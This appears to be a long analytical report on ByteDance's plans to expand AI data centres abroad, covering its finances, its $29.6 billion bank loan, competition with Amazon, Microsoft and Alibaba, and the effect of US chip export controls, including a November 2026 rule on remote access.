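These totals are only a rough measure of competition in AI. Amazon's spending includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and Meta builds mainly for its own apps. ByteDance's budget has to cover Douyin and Doubao in China as well as everything abroad. The $35 billion it might spend outside China is less than a fifth of Amazon's budget, and part of that would go to TikTok.

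ByteDance can compete in a particular country without matching Amazon's total spending. A few billion dollars would pay for a substantial cloud business in Thailand or Saudi Arabia. But large multinational companies often want a provider with data centres in most of the places where they operate, and Amazon and Microsoft have spent well over a decade building those.

### Whether cheaper construction narrows the gap

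ByteDance might get more for its money than the US companies do, because Chinese contractors build data centres quickly and cheaply. For the site in Johor, Chindata made the computer rooms, power equipment and cooling systems as standard modules in Chinese factories, then shipped them to Malaysia. Workers installed them in less than 30 days, according to 虎嗅. That excludes the time needed to prepare the land, get permits and connect the site to the grid, but faster assembly still reduces the time that expensive servers sit unused.

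The saving is limited because the building is a small part of the total cost. Omnia wanted to borrow $1.2 billion for Pecém, a $10 billion project. Developers usually add their own money, but even if the loan covered only half of Omnia's costs, those costs would be $2.4 billion, or 24% of the total. Most of the rest is presumably for servers and network equipment.

If ByteDance could put up its buildings for half of what the US companies pay, and buildings accounted for 24% of the cost of each American data centre, it would save 12% overall. Its $70 billion would then buy as much as $79.5 billion spent by an American rival, equal to 11% of the four US companies' total spending instead of 9.7%. To match their average of $181 billion, ByteDance would need to pay 61% less than they do for everything, including the chips.

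Equipment can cost ByteDance more abroad. A report cited by 虎嗅 found that building a data centre in Brazil without tax relief cost nearly 40% more than in other countries, mainly because of import taxes on servers and other core equipment. At Pecém, the tax exemption probably matters more to ByteDance than the cost of building materials.

Renting narrows the gap more, at least in theory. ByteDance leases the building at Pecém, as it does most of its Chinese data centres, but the US companies lease data centres too.

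Amazon can also expand cheaply at data centres it already owns. AWS says changing how it distributes power and computing work there has added 750 megawatts of usable capacity a year, according to EconoTimes. That is two and a half times the power of Pecém's first phase, and a newcomer with few data centres can't do the same.

### Trust and data law

Many foreign companies will hesitate to give ByteDance sensitive data. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and customers can't easily check how a Chinese company would respond to a request. TikTok says that Chinese authorities have never asked it for European users' data and that it has never given them any.

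Local data centres help companies comply with laws that require data to stay in a particular country, but companies can still break privacy law by letting staff abroad access that data. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates TikTok for the European Union, fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of data to China. Staff there had remote access to the data, and TikTok had not shown that it was protected as well as in Europe. A new data centre in Finland would not satisfy the regulator if engineers in Beijing could still log in to it.

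BytePlus could let a local company such as Mobily run the site and control access. That might be enough for a shop or a games studio, but a bank or a government department would probably want stronger guarantees, especially if BytePlus still supplied the software and updates from China.

### The US market and existing contracts

ByteDance can't expect to win many large customers in the US, where Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok because of its Chinese ownership. That is a serious loss, but the market elsewhere is also big. Microsoft earned about half of its revenue outside the US in the year to June 2025. ByteDance could build a large business in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East without any American customers, although American multinationals would probably keep their foreign offices on AWS or Azure too.

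Existing contracts protect Amazon and Microsoft almost everywhere, because customers often promise to spend a certain amount over several years in return for a discount. Moving to a new provider also means copying huge amounts of data, rewriting software and retraining staff. Microsoft can sell Azure together with Windows and Office, which most large companies already use.

These ties are weaker for AI. A company can keep its databases on Azure while sending some of its requests to a ByteDance model, and its marketing department can buy Seedance videos. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will also ban cloud providers from charging customers to switch. ByteDance could begin with TikTok's merchants and advertisers, who already have accounts with the company and need a steady supply of videos.

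### Competition from Alibaba

Where customers do want a Chinese provider, Alibaba is often ahead. It opened a cloud service in São Paulo in August 2026 with two local partners, 虎嗅 reports. One designs customers' systems, and the other connects them to existing software and trains staff. Alibaba can already sell to Brazilian companies, while ByteDance is still in preliminary talks about a data centre to serve them. Both will compete with AWS, which has been in São Paulo since 2011, and Google, which plans to double its cloud capacity in Brazil by 2030.

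Alibaba also opened a cloud site in Amsterdam in October, a few weeks after announcing its European expansion. It offers a wider range of ordinary cloud services than ByteDance, which gives it an advantage with companies that need databases and storage as well as AI. Many of its Qwen models are free to download, so customers who distrust Chinese companies can try them on their own computers first. ByteDance's main advantages over Alibaba abroad are Seedance and TikTok's huge audience, which may matter more to an advertiser or video producer than to a bank choosing a cloud provider.

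## Falling profit and a $29.6 billion loan, June to October 2026

ByteDance's profit fell slightly in the first half of 2026, although its revenue grew by about 30%. In September the company borrowed $29.6 billion, nearly three times the size of its previous international loan. It earns enough to cover the $30 billion budget without borrowing, but not the $70 billion one.

### Revenue and profit

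ByteDance's net profit between January and June fell by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier, to $20 billion, according to the three people who spoke to The Information. Revenue was $120 billion, and TechNode says TikTok's international advertising and e-commerce provided much of the growth. 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) reported that ByteDance did not comment on the figures.

According to the same article, ByteDance's net margin, the share of revenue left as profit after all costs and taxes, fell from 26% in 2023 to 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figures in now財經's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%*, a Hong Kong summary of the same report, imply a margin of 21% for that year too. The table shows money in billions of dollars and splits 2025 into two halves, calculated from the growth rates.

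| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | | 26% |
| 2024 | 155 | 33 | 21% |
| 2025 | 200 | 42 | 21% |
| First half of 2025 (calculated) | 92 | 20 to 22 | 22% to 24% |
| Second half of 2025 (calculated) | 108 | 20 to 22 | 19% to 20% |
| First half of 2026 | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |

The margin therefore seems to have started falling again in the second half of 2025, which fits Li Liang's admission that operating margins fell then. Profit has stayed at a little over $20 billion per half-year since early 2025, while revenue has grown by $28 billion.

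AI spending may not explain the whole fall since 2023. More than half of it came in 2024, when ByteDance was spending much less on AI than it is now. TikTok was also expanding its shopping business abroad that year, and shopping is usually less profitable than advertising.

The exchange rate also makes ByteDance's results look better in dollars. The yuan was roughly 5% stronger against the dollar in early 2026 than a year before, and ByteDance earns about 70% of its revenue in China. If The Information's sources measured growth in dollars, three or four percentage points of the 30% came from the exchange rate, and profit fell more in yuan than in dollars.

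### How AI spending lowers profit

ByteDance's costs, including tax, rose from about $71 billion in the first half of 2025 to $100 billion in the same period of 2026. Some of that increase was unrelated to AI, because a growing shopping business has to pay for more promotions, deliveries and staff.

Much of what ByteDance spends on AI reduces profit immediately. The company records researchers' salaries, electricity for training runs and rent on data centres as costs in the period it incurs them, even if the resulting model earns nothing for another year. Answering Doubao users' questions also costs money every day, and the app brings in very little revenue.

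ByteDance doesn't publish these costs separately, but Alibaba's accounts suggest their size. Alibaba's AI models and apps lost 13.9 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in the June quarter, according to InternetUA, which would be about $4 billion over two such quarters. If ByteDance had kept its 21% margin in the first half of 2026, it would have earned a profit of about $25 billion, $5 billion more than it did. Doubao has more than twice as many users as Alibaba's Qwen, and ByteDance also trains expensive video models, so AI losses could easily account for the whole $5 billion.

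The cost of servers and chips reduces profit over the years after purchase, through depreciation. If ByteDance spreads that cost evenly over five years, machines bought since the start of 2025 would have added only about $3 billion to its costs in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, about a tenth of the total increase. Most of the depreciation from the 2026 budget is still to come, and it will reduce profit even if ByteDance stops buying machines.

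### The loan

ByteDance approached banks in June 2026 for about $20 billion, which would have been its largest loan outside China. It wanted to borrow for three years, with an option to extend to five, according to *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle. In 2024 it had borrowed $10.8 billion from about 20 lenders.

Asia's loan market had just had its weakest first half in 16 years, 钛媒体 reported, so banks had few other large, profitable companies to lend to when ByteDance asked for the loan. By the deadline they had offered more than $30 billion, and ByteDance increased the loan to $29.6 billion. The only larger dollar loan in Asia in 2026 was a $40 billion bridge loan (a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with other funding) to the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

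Dina (2026), in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*, reports that ByteDance will also pay a lower margin on the new loan, initially 68 basis points over SOFR, compared with 85 on its previous loan. SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is the average cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government bonds, and banks use it as a benchmark for larger loans. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The lower margin saves ByteDance about $50 million a year on $29.6 billion.

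The total interest depends on SOFR, which changes every day. If SOFR averaged 4%, ByteDance would pay about $1.4 billion a year, or 3.5% of its annual profit at the current pace. The margin will change if ByteDance extends the loan beyond three years.

Early reports said the banks were still settling their shares of the loan and nobody had signed. ByteDance later signed the agreement with 28 banks, according to now財經's *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*, which cites Bloomberg and says the signing happened the previous week. 香港商報's *字節跳動傳獲28家銀行逾2300億貸款* (2026) reported the same on 14 September, so the signing probably took place in the week of 7 September.

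Fifteen Chinese banks provided $18.9 billion, or 64% of the money. ICBC lent $3 billion, Bank of China $2.5 billion and China Construction Bank $1.5 billion. The Chinese state controls all three, and they may have had political as well as commercial reasons to support one of the country's leading AI companies. The 13 foreign banks lent $10.7 billion, including $1.5 billion from HSBC. Their total was as much as ByteDance raised from all its lenders in 2024, so its spending plans don't seem to have put them off.

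Banks had offered to lend 50% more than ByteDance originally requested, but it borrowed nearly the full amount offered. It would probably have had to pay more to borrow a larger sum, such as $40 billion.

ByteDance can use the loan for "general corporate purposes", a standard phrase that allows almost anything. Some of the money may go towards commitments abroad. InternetUA cites a Reuters report that ByteDance is reserving space in several data centres in Southeast Asia under binding contracts, so it will have to pay even if it doesn't need the space. ByteDance could also use part of the loan to repay the one from 2024. Repaying all $10.8 billion would leave $18.8 billion of new money.

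### Moonton and the share buyback

ByteDance is also selling businesses that matter less to its AI plans. In March 2026 it agreed to sell Moonton, the main part of its games business, to the Saudi company Savvy Games Group for more than $6 billion. 钛媒体 links the sale to ByteDance's effort to focus on AI. ByteDance had already separated from Dongchedi, a car information service, which raised about $600 million from investors in 2024.

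The money from selling Moonton would cover only about a month of spending at $70 billion a year. ByteDance also loses any future profit from Moonton.

In November ByteDance told shareholders in a letter that it would buy back up to $6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at about $400 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. The valuation was 20% higher than in its last buyback, a year earlier. ByteDance is private, so buybacks are one of the few ways its investors can turn their shares into cash. But it would probably have postponed this one if it had been desperate for money.

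### Whether ByteDance has enough money

Doubling ByteDance's first-half profit gives an estimate of $40 billion for 2026. This is reasonable because profit was about the same in both halves of 2025, though rising AI costs could make the second half of 2026 less profitable. The table compares this estimate with the two reported budgets, in billions of dollars. It assumes that Savvy pays for Moonton this year and that ByteDance completes the buyback.

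| | $30 billion budget | $70 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| Profit at the first half's rate | 40 | 40 |
| Capital spending | −30 | −70 |
| Profit minus capital spending | 10 | −30 |
| Bank loan | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Sale of Moonton | 6 | 6 |
| Share buyback | −6 | −6 |
| Left over | 39.6 | −0.4 |

ByteDance wouldn't need the loan in 2026 on the smaller budget, but on the larger one its spending would exceed its profit by $30 billion, almost exactly the size of the loan. This may be a coincidence, since ByteDance originally asked for only $20 billion, but it suggests that the company was at least preparing to spend much more than $30 billion.

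The table is only a rough guide because depreciation reduces profit but not cash. If ByteDance spent $70 billion evenly over 2026, the equipment it has bought since the start of 2024 would produce about $14 billion of depreciation that year on the five-year schedule. Adding that back to profit brings the cash from its business to about $54 billion and cuts the shortfall on the larger budget from $30 billion to $16 billion.

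Other differences between profit and cash can go in either direction. Prepayments to suppliers use cash early, while a company whose investments rise in value can report a profit without receiving any cash. Alibaba's net profit more than tripled in the September quarter, but most of the increase came from investment gains, according to 王. By contrast, changes in the cost of preferred stock and options reduced ByteDance's reported profit by tens of billions of dollars in 2025.

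ByteDance probably has savings too. It made $75 billion in profit over 2024 and 2025, and reportedly invested about $36 billion in those years. It has also spent money on buybacks and other things, and it doesn't publish its cash balance, but it could well have started 2026 with tens of billions of dollars in cash.

If so, ByteDance may have borrowed partly because it earns most of its revenue in yuan and China restricts how much money companies can move abroad. A dollar loan from outside the mainland lets it fund data centres in Thailand or Brazil without transferring profits out of China.

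The possible $100 billion budget for 2027 would be much harder to pay for. If ByteDance's business kept earning $54 billion a year in cash, it would be $46 billion short, which is more than one and a half times the 2026 loan and more than SoftBank borrowed. Assuming the same depreciation schedule and $70 billion of spending in 2026, depreciation would also rise by about $17 billion from 2026 to 2027, cutting annual profit from $40 billion to about $23 billion before any tax saving. ByteDance would still be profitable when it sought loans, but it would have far more debt.

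If revenue rose by another 30% in 2027 and ByteDance kept a fifth of the extra money, it would earn about $14 billion more, which would cover less than a third of the shortfall.

### How Alibaba and Tencent pay

Alibaba is already spending far more cash than it earns. In the June quarter, its operations brought in 22.9 billion yuan, about a third of its capital spending, which left free cash flow at minus 44.7 billion yuan (minus $6.7 billion).

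Tencent's cash flow was minus 13.8 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) in the same quarter, but would have been plus 37.6 billion without advance payments for computing power. Alibaba's ordinary business, by contrast, didn't earn enough to cover what it was buying. By November Baidu's cash flow was also negative, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Stan.

Even on its $70 billion budget, ByteDance might be in a better position than Alibaba. Its estimated shortfall of $16 billion for the year compares with about $27 billion for Alibaba if every quarter were like the June one. (Alibaba's capital spending fell in the next quarter, so its actual deficit may be smaller.)

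On 24 August Alibaba raised HK$80 billion, or about $10.2 billion, by selling 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each. This was its first such sale since it listed in Hong Kong in 2019, and within an hour investors had ordered more shares than it was offering. Alibaba plans to spend about 60% of the money on expanding its computing power worldwide and the rest on very large AI data centres and improvements to its ordinary cloud services. The money would cover its cash deficit for about four and a half months at the June quarter's rate. Alibaba had also raised $3.2 billion in September 2025 from convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares.

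Tencent has borrowed from bond investors instead. In June 2026 it sold nearly $4.7 billion of bonds in dollars and yuan, its largest issue since 2020. It planned to use the money to replace older debt and for other purposes, including AI products. By October it was considering another issue of up to $5 billion.

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had raised or were trying to raise a total of $56.7 billion, according to InternetUA. ByteDance's loan accounts for more than half of that.

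Alibaba never has to repay the money from its share sale, but its existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company. ByteDance could sell shares privately to a few large investors, but at a valuation of $400 billion, raising $30 billion would mean giving up about 7% of the company. Borrowing is cheaper as long as ByteDance can repay the loan, because the new investors' share of current profits would be about $2.8 billion a year, twice the estimated interest, and they would keep receiving a share indefinitely.

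CapLight, a company that tracks private share trades, puts ByteDance's value higher, at about $630 billion, now財經 reports. That makes selling shares look less costly, because ByteDance could raise $30 billion by giving up less than 5% of the company. But a few investors buying small stakes may pay much more per share than ByteDance could get in a sale that large.

### The argument over returns

Rhodium Group doubts that China's technology companies can keep paying for AI on this scale. In its survey of 13 listed companies, AI labs' revenue covered less than 8% of 2026 spending. Logan Wright, a Rhodium partner who co-wrote the report, told the *New York Times* that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than US limits on chips.

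Chinese companies have less outside money to draw on than American ones. Stanford reports that private investors put $12.4 billion into AI in China in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the US. Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of all China's AI models at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, compared the Chinese companies to someone running on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

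The 8% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it compares one year's revenue with the full price of machines that last several years. Rhodium's measure of lab revenue may also leave out what cloud providers earn by renting out the same machines. But the companies have to pay the full price up front, so the figure still helps in judging how much money they need to find.

ByteDance, which Rhodium didn't survey, does better than that average on its smaller budget of $30 billion. Its model business was bringing in $4 billion a year by July, which is 13% of that budget but only 6% of $70 billion. Spread over five years, $70 billion of equipment would cost $14 billion a year. The model business's revenue would cover less than a third of that, even if it had no other costs.

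ByteDance has to rely on the rest of its business for the remainder, which is growing much faster than its rivals. Its revenue rose by about 30% in the first half of 2026, while Tencent's rose by 8% and Alibaba's by 10% in the third quarter. It can also borrow cheaply, and its loan was more than twice as large as all the private investment in Chinese AI in 2025. Many smaller AI companies depend on investors whose confidence can change quickly. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell by 43% between late July and late November, which could make it harder for a company such as DeepSeek to list in 2027 as planned.

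ByteDance may also earn a return on AI without selling it. Better models can help it choose videos that people watch for longer, match advertisements to the right viewers and let merchants make advertisements more cheaply. ByteDance is on course for about $240 billion of revenue in 2026, so a 6% gain would add more than $14 billion. That would cover a year's depreciation on $70 billion of equipment if the extra revenue cost nothing to earn. An outsider would struggle to spot a gain of that size in a company growing by 30% a year.

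That also makes the argument hard to test. TikTok was growing quickly before the latest spending, and ByteDance has published nothing that separates the effect of better AI from that of more users, more advertisements or the expansion of TikTok Shop. The fall in its margin shows that any gains from better AI haven't yet kept up with rising costs. Rhodium's warning therefore seems too pessimistic about ByteDance's ability to pay for its 2026 spending, but it could well apply to a $100 billion budget in 2027.

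ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems prepared for lower profits. In a rare public comment, he said the company should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals, 钛媒体 reports. ByteDance has no stock-market investors who might sell their shares after a few bad quarters, but it must repay the banks' $29.6 billion in 2029, or in 2031 if it extends the loan.

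## Chips for the plan and the US rule of November 2026

ByteDance can probably pay for its 2026 plan, but it can't simply order the chips. It needs US permission to buy the best ones, Chinese permission to import them, and manufacturers with spare capacity. In November 2026 the US also began requiring licences for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of AI computing to Chinese companies. The new rule is a bigger problem for ByteDance's plan to sell AI abroad than for TikTok.

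### Nvidia's H200 in China

ByteDance began 2026 hoping to spend part of the 85 billion yuan it had set aside for processors on Nvidia's H200. On 13 January the Commerce Department changed its policy to allow the sales that President Trump had announced in December. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, would consider applications to sell the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

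Sellers had to show that the exports wouldn't take production capacity away from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips. The Federal Register text also limited shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half of what American users received.

All Chinese buyers share that quota. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, 85 billion yuan would buy about 418,000 H200s. Nvidia could sell that many in China only if it shipped at least 836,000 for use in the US, and even then there might be none left for Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese buyers. American companies can buy newer chips, so their orders for the H200 may not raise the quota much.

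The easier policy covers only direct exports from the US, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from another country. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so those would have to be shipped to the US first to qualify. Buyers must also screen their customers to keep banned organisations from using the chips remotely. That would be a lot of work for Volcano Engine, which has more than 1.1 million customers.

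Importing the H200 into China required Beijing's approval as well as Washington's, and in early May Beijing had still not given it. Tencent's plan to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 is weak evidence that Beijing later changed its mind. The company would hardly have budgeted so much if it expected either government to block every purchase, but it may have wanted some of those chips for data centres abroad.

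Even if both governments approved every H200 order, ByteDance would use older chips than its American competitors. The US still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Buying and renting chips abroad

Building outside China doesn't free ByteDance from US controls. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The requirement became less clear in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. On 31 May 2026, four days after Bloomberg reported ByteDance's $70 billion plan, new guidance confirmed that the requirement still applied, according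 to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026).

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. ByteDance runs its business from Beijing, so a TikTok subsidiary in Thailand needs a licence just as its parent would, even though international investors own about 60% of ByteDance.

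Renting chips was different because BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy advanced Nvidia chips and let a Chinese company use them remotely, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ByteDance had planned to rent more chips this way if it couldn't buy enough of its own.

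Renting chips abroad is especially useful for training. A chatbot's computers should be reasonably close to its users so that it answers quickly, but a company can train a model almost anywhere and then run it in China. Losing access to those rented chips could therefore affect the models ByteDance offers at home.

### What the November rule requires

BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which it describes as unusual.

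The US government was under pressure to act. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a week earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

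BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to significant computing power. The same applies to customers from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. As in the older requirement, a foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

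These duties fall mainly on chip sellers and data-centre operators, who must investigate who owns and controls their customers. An operator also needs a licence if it bought its chips for other customers and later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company. ByteDance will therefore depend on landlords and cloud providers to apply for licences, and some may prefer customers that bring less paperwork and legal risk.

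Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027. Under the rule, those without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying more American chips.

The public can comment until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS would then have only about four weeks to change the rule before the deadline for existing services, so operators can't safely wait to see whether it does. Morrison Foerster also says that BIS made "contestable" claims about the legality of some earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely, so operators may worry about their past contracts as well as new ones.

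Under the second main requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the customer is Chinese. BIS sees a higher risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on to prohibited users. Companies with headquarters in the US and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

BIS will decide remote-access applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. But the rule's stated purpose is to hinder Chinese companies from training advanced AI models on American chips, so an application to train the next Doubao seems unlikely to succeed. A request to run a small commercial service might do better, especially if President Trump wants to preserve the trade truce with China. Pressure from Congress makes approval less likely, as several Senate bills would tighten chip controls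 further.

### How much computing counts as significant

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Reaching the threshold takes about 760 H200s, or 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

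That is a small installation for ByteDance's plans. At $30,000 each, 760 chips would cost about $23 million. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H200s and draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so all 760 would need about 1 megawatt. The first phase at Pecém will have about 200 megawatts for its computers.

The threshold is also low compared with what developers use to train large models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H200. That cluster was about 2.7 times the threshold, even though V3 was famous for needing unusually little computing power. A smaller group of chips can still train a model, but it takes longer.

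BIS counts the computing power of linked data centres together. Suppose an operator supplies a Chinese customer with 500 H200s at each of two sites. Each site has about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the operator connects the sites so that they share work and data as one system, the total is about 15.8 million TPP and the requirement applies.

The threshold applies to inference as well as training, and a popular chatbot or video generator could easily need more than 760 chips. BytePlus could serve a few small customers below the threshold, but it could not build a serious competitor to Amazon's cloud business that way.

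### ByteDance's sites abroad

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", including those of social media companies, from the remote-access requirement. The exemption should let TikTok keep using rented American chips for its main function, recommending videos. BIS may have to decide whether the exemption also covers tasks other than recommendation, such as checking videos for banned content.

The exemption doesn't seem to help with the other two requirements. According to BIS's summary of the rule, it applies only to remote access, and the separate exemption for the five countries covers only companies based in the US. If ByteDance wanted to install advanced American chips in Thailand or Brazil, it would probably need a licence even if only TikTok used them.

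The table shows which of the new requirements would probably apply to each site, inferred from the rule and the sites' reported uses. It assumes that ByteDance wants large numbers of advanced American chips there. The older requirement for Chinese-owned companies would also apply wherever ByteDance bought the chips itself.

| Site | Licence because of the country | Licence for remote access |
|---|---|---|
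| Thailand, both projects | Yes | Not for TikTok's recommendations, but yes for a chatbot or cloud services |
| Malaysia | Yes | Depends on what ByteDance does there |
| Pecém, first phase | Yes | Probably not for most of TikTok's work |
| Brazil, outside the port | Yes | Yes, if it sells AI services |
| Finland | No | Probably not, if mainly for TikTok |
| Saudi Arabia | Probably, under an older requirement that the rule restores | Yes, above the threshold |

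Thailand, Malaysia and Brazil account for about $41 billion of the $42 billion that ByteDance and its partners have planned to spend on foreign data centres. Most of that money is not necessarily at risk, because it also has to pay for buildings, storage and ordinary servers, which don't need these licences, and a video app uses a lot of storage. ByteDance could go ahead with much of the work for TikTok and still be unable to install the chips it would need for an AI cloud business in those countries.

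The rule may have delayed Omnia's loan for Pecém because lenders are asking how the developer would repay it if its only customer had trouble filling the building. ByteDance also has binding contracts in Southeast Asia, and it may have to pay for space that it can't use as planned if the operators there can't get licences.

The rule affects BytePlus's Saudi project even though ByteDance isn't building anything there. Many of its customers will presumably be Saudi, but the rule covers computing supplied, directly or indirectly, "to or for" a company with a Chinese parent. Mobily, which owns the data centres, would probably need a licence once the advanced chips it provided to BytePlus passed the threshold.

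American cloud providers gain an advantage in the five countries. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can use the newest American chips in Singapore or São Paulo without a licence, provided the exporters file their reports, which Stan says are due monthly. BytePlus may have to make a customer in Bangkok wait for US approval, and a lower price won't help much if the customer needs the service now.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chip sales. That gives Thailand, which has already asked dozens of data-centre developers to consider a pause, another reason to look closely at a Chinese company's project.

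### The move to Chinese chips

Within about two weeks of the rule, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were reconsidering what to buy in 2027. According to Reuters' sources, as TechNode summarised them, Tencent might move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Huawei would remain its largest domestic chip supplier, and Enflame, a Tencent-backed chipmaker, could also receive more. Alibaba was giving greater priority to its own T-Head processors. ByteDance planned to spend more on processors it designs itself and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the companies had settled the amounts.

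The shift may be small relative to total spending. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital spending would be about 326 billion yuan a year, and its Nvidia budget would be about 9% of that. Moving half of that budget would affect less than 5% of capital spending. The Nvidia figure is a minimum, but it suggests that Tencent already expected to rely mainly on other equipment. ByteDance's Nvidia budget could be proportionally larger because it is building so much abroad.

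Chinese chips are easier to use for inference than for training. A company can divide users' questions among separate groups of chips, so a slow group delays only the questions sent to it. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and all of them may wait for the slowest. Engineers also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. ByteDance can do that once for a model that answers users' questions, but may have to repeat it for training because its researchers keep changing their methods.

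Domestic chips could therefore do much of the computing for Doubao's daily use before they replaced Nvidia chips in training. ByteDance could then save its best Nvidia chips for research.

ByteDance's own processors could suit its work even better. A company that designs a chip for a few tasks, such as ranking videos or running Doubao, can leave out features that other customers would want. It also avoids paying another chip designer's profit margin. But designing a chip is expensive, so the company has to use many of them to recover the cost. ByteDance is one of the few companies in China large enough to do so.

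The November rule also tightened the checks on foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. A foundry outside China must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it has an accepted way of showing otherwise. BIS has removed some of those ways for designers from China and other countries that need a licence. ByteDance may therefore find it harder to get a foreign foundry to make the most powerful processors it designs.

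ByteDance has agreed to develop custom chips with Qualcomm, but Qualcomm is also an American company and, like Nvidia, would need a licence to supply any chips powerful enough to fall under US controls. The agreement could be useful for less powerful inference chips, but it can't guarantee ByteDance a substitute for Nvidia's best products.

### Limits on production in China

Chinese foundries can make processors for ByteDance and its suppliers without foreign factories, but they don't have enough capacity for everyone. Reuters named this shortage and the restrictions on foreign manufacturing as constraints on the companies' plans. Even if ByteDance offers to pay more, Huawei and Cambricon can't quickly meet a surge in orders.

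US controls also make it hard for Chinese chipmakers to expand. Since October 2022 the controls have covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and Chinese manufacturers can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They can make fairly advanced processors with older machines, but the process takes more steps and produces more faulty chips. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits beside the processor, and the US controls cover that too.

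The penalties are large enough to worry equipment suppliers. In February 2026 the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally sending chipmaking machines through South Korea to a restricted customer in China. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the machines' value of about $126 million.

In August 2025 BIS also said it would not license equipment to expand or upgrade foreign-owned chip plants in China. Those plants mostly make memory, which servers need as well as AI processors. Rising memory prices have already made ByteDance's plan more expensive.

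The limits could tighten. One of the Senate proposals would press the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. That could do more harm to the supply of Chinese-made chips than the remote-access rule, because Chinese foundries would have fewer places to buy machines and spare parts.

### A setback abroad and more orders at home

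So far, there is better evidence that the rule is a defeat for ByteDance's foreign ambitions than that it helps China build its own chip industry. The licence requirements already apply in the countries where ByteDance is building most, and they favour the American companies it wants to challenge. Alibaba's warning of lower investment and slower cloud growth also supports the first view.

The damage from the US rule depends on what ByteDance meant by challenging the top US companies abroad. TikTok can continue competing with YouTube and Meta. But ByteDance will find it much harder to sell language models and video generation from foreign data centres, and those are the services that would compete with Amazon and Microsoft.

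ByteDance's money would let Chinese chipmakers sell more chips almost at once if they have been short of orders. Reuters' account suggests they have instead been short of factory capacity, in which case the money would mostly raise prices and lengthen waiting times during 2027. Larger and more predictable orders could still persuade manufacturers to build factories, but those take years to build and equip.

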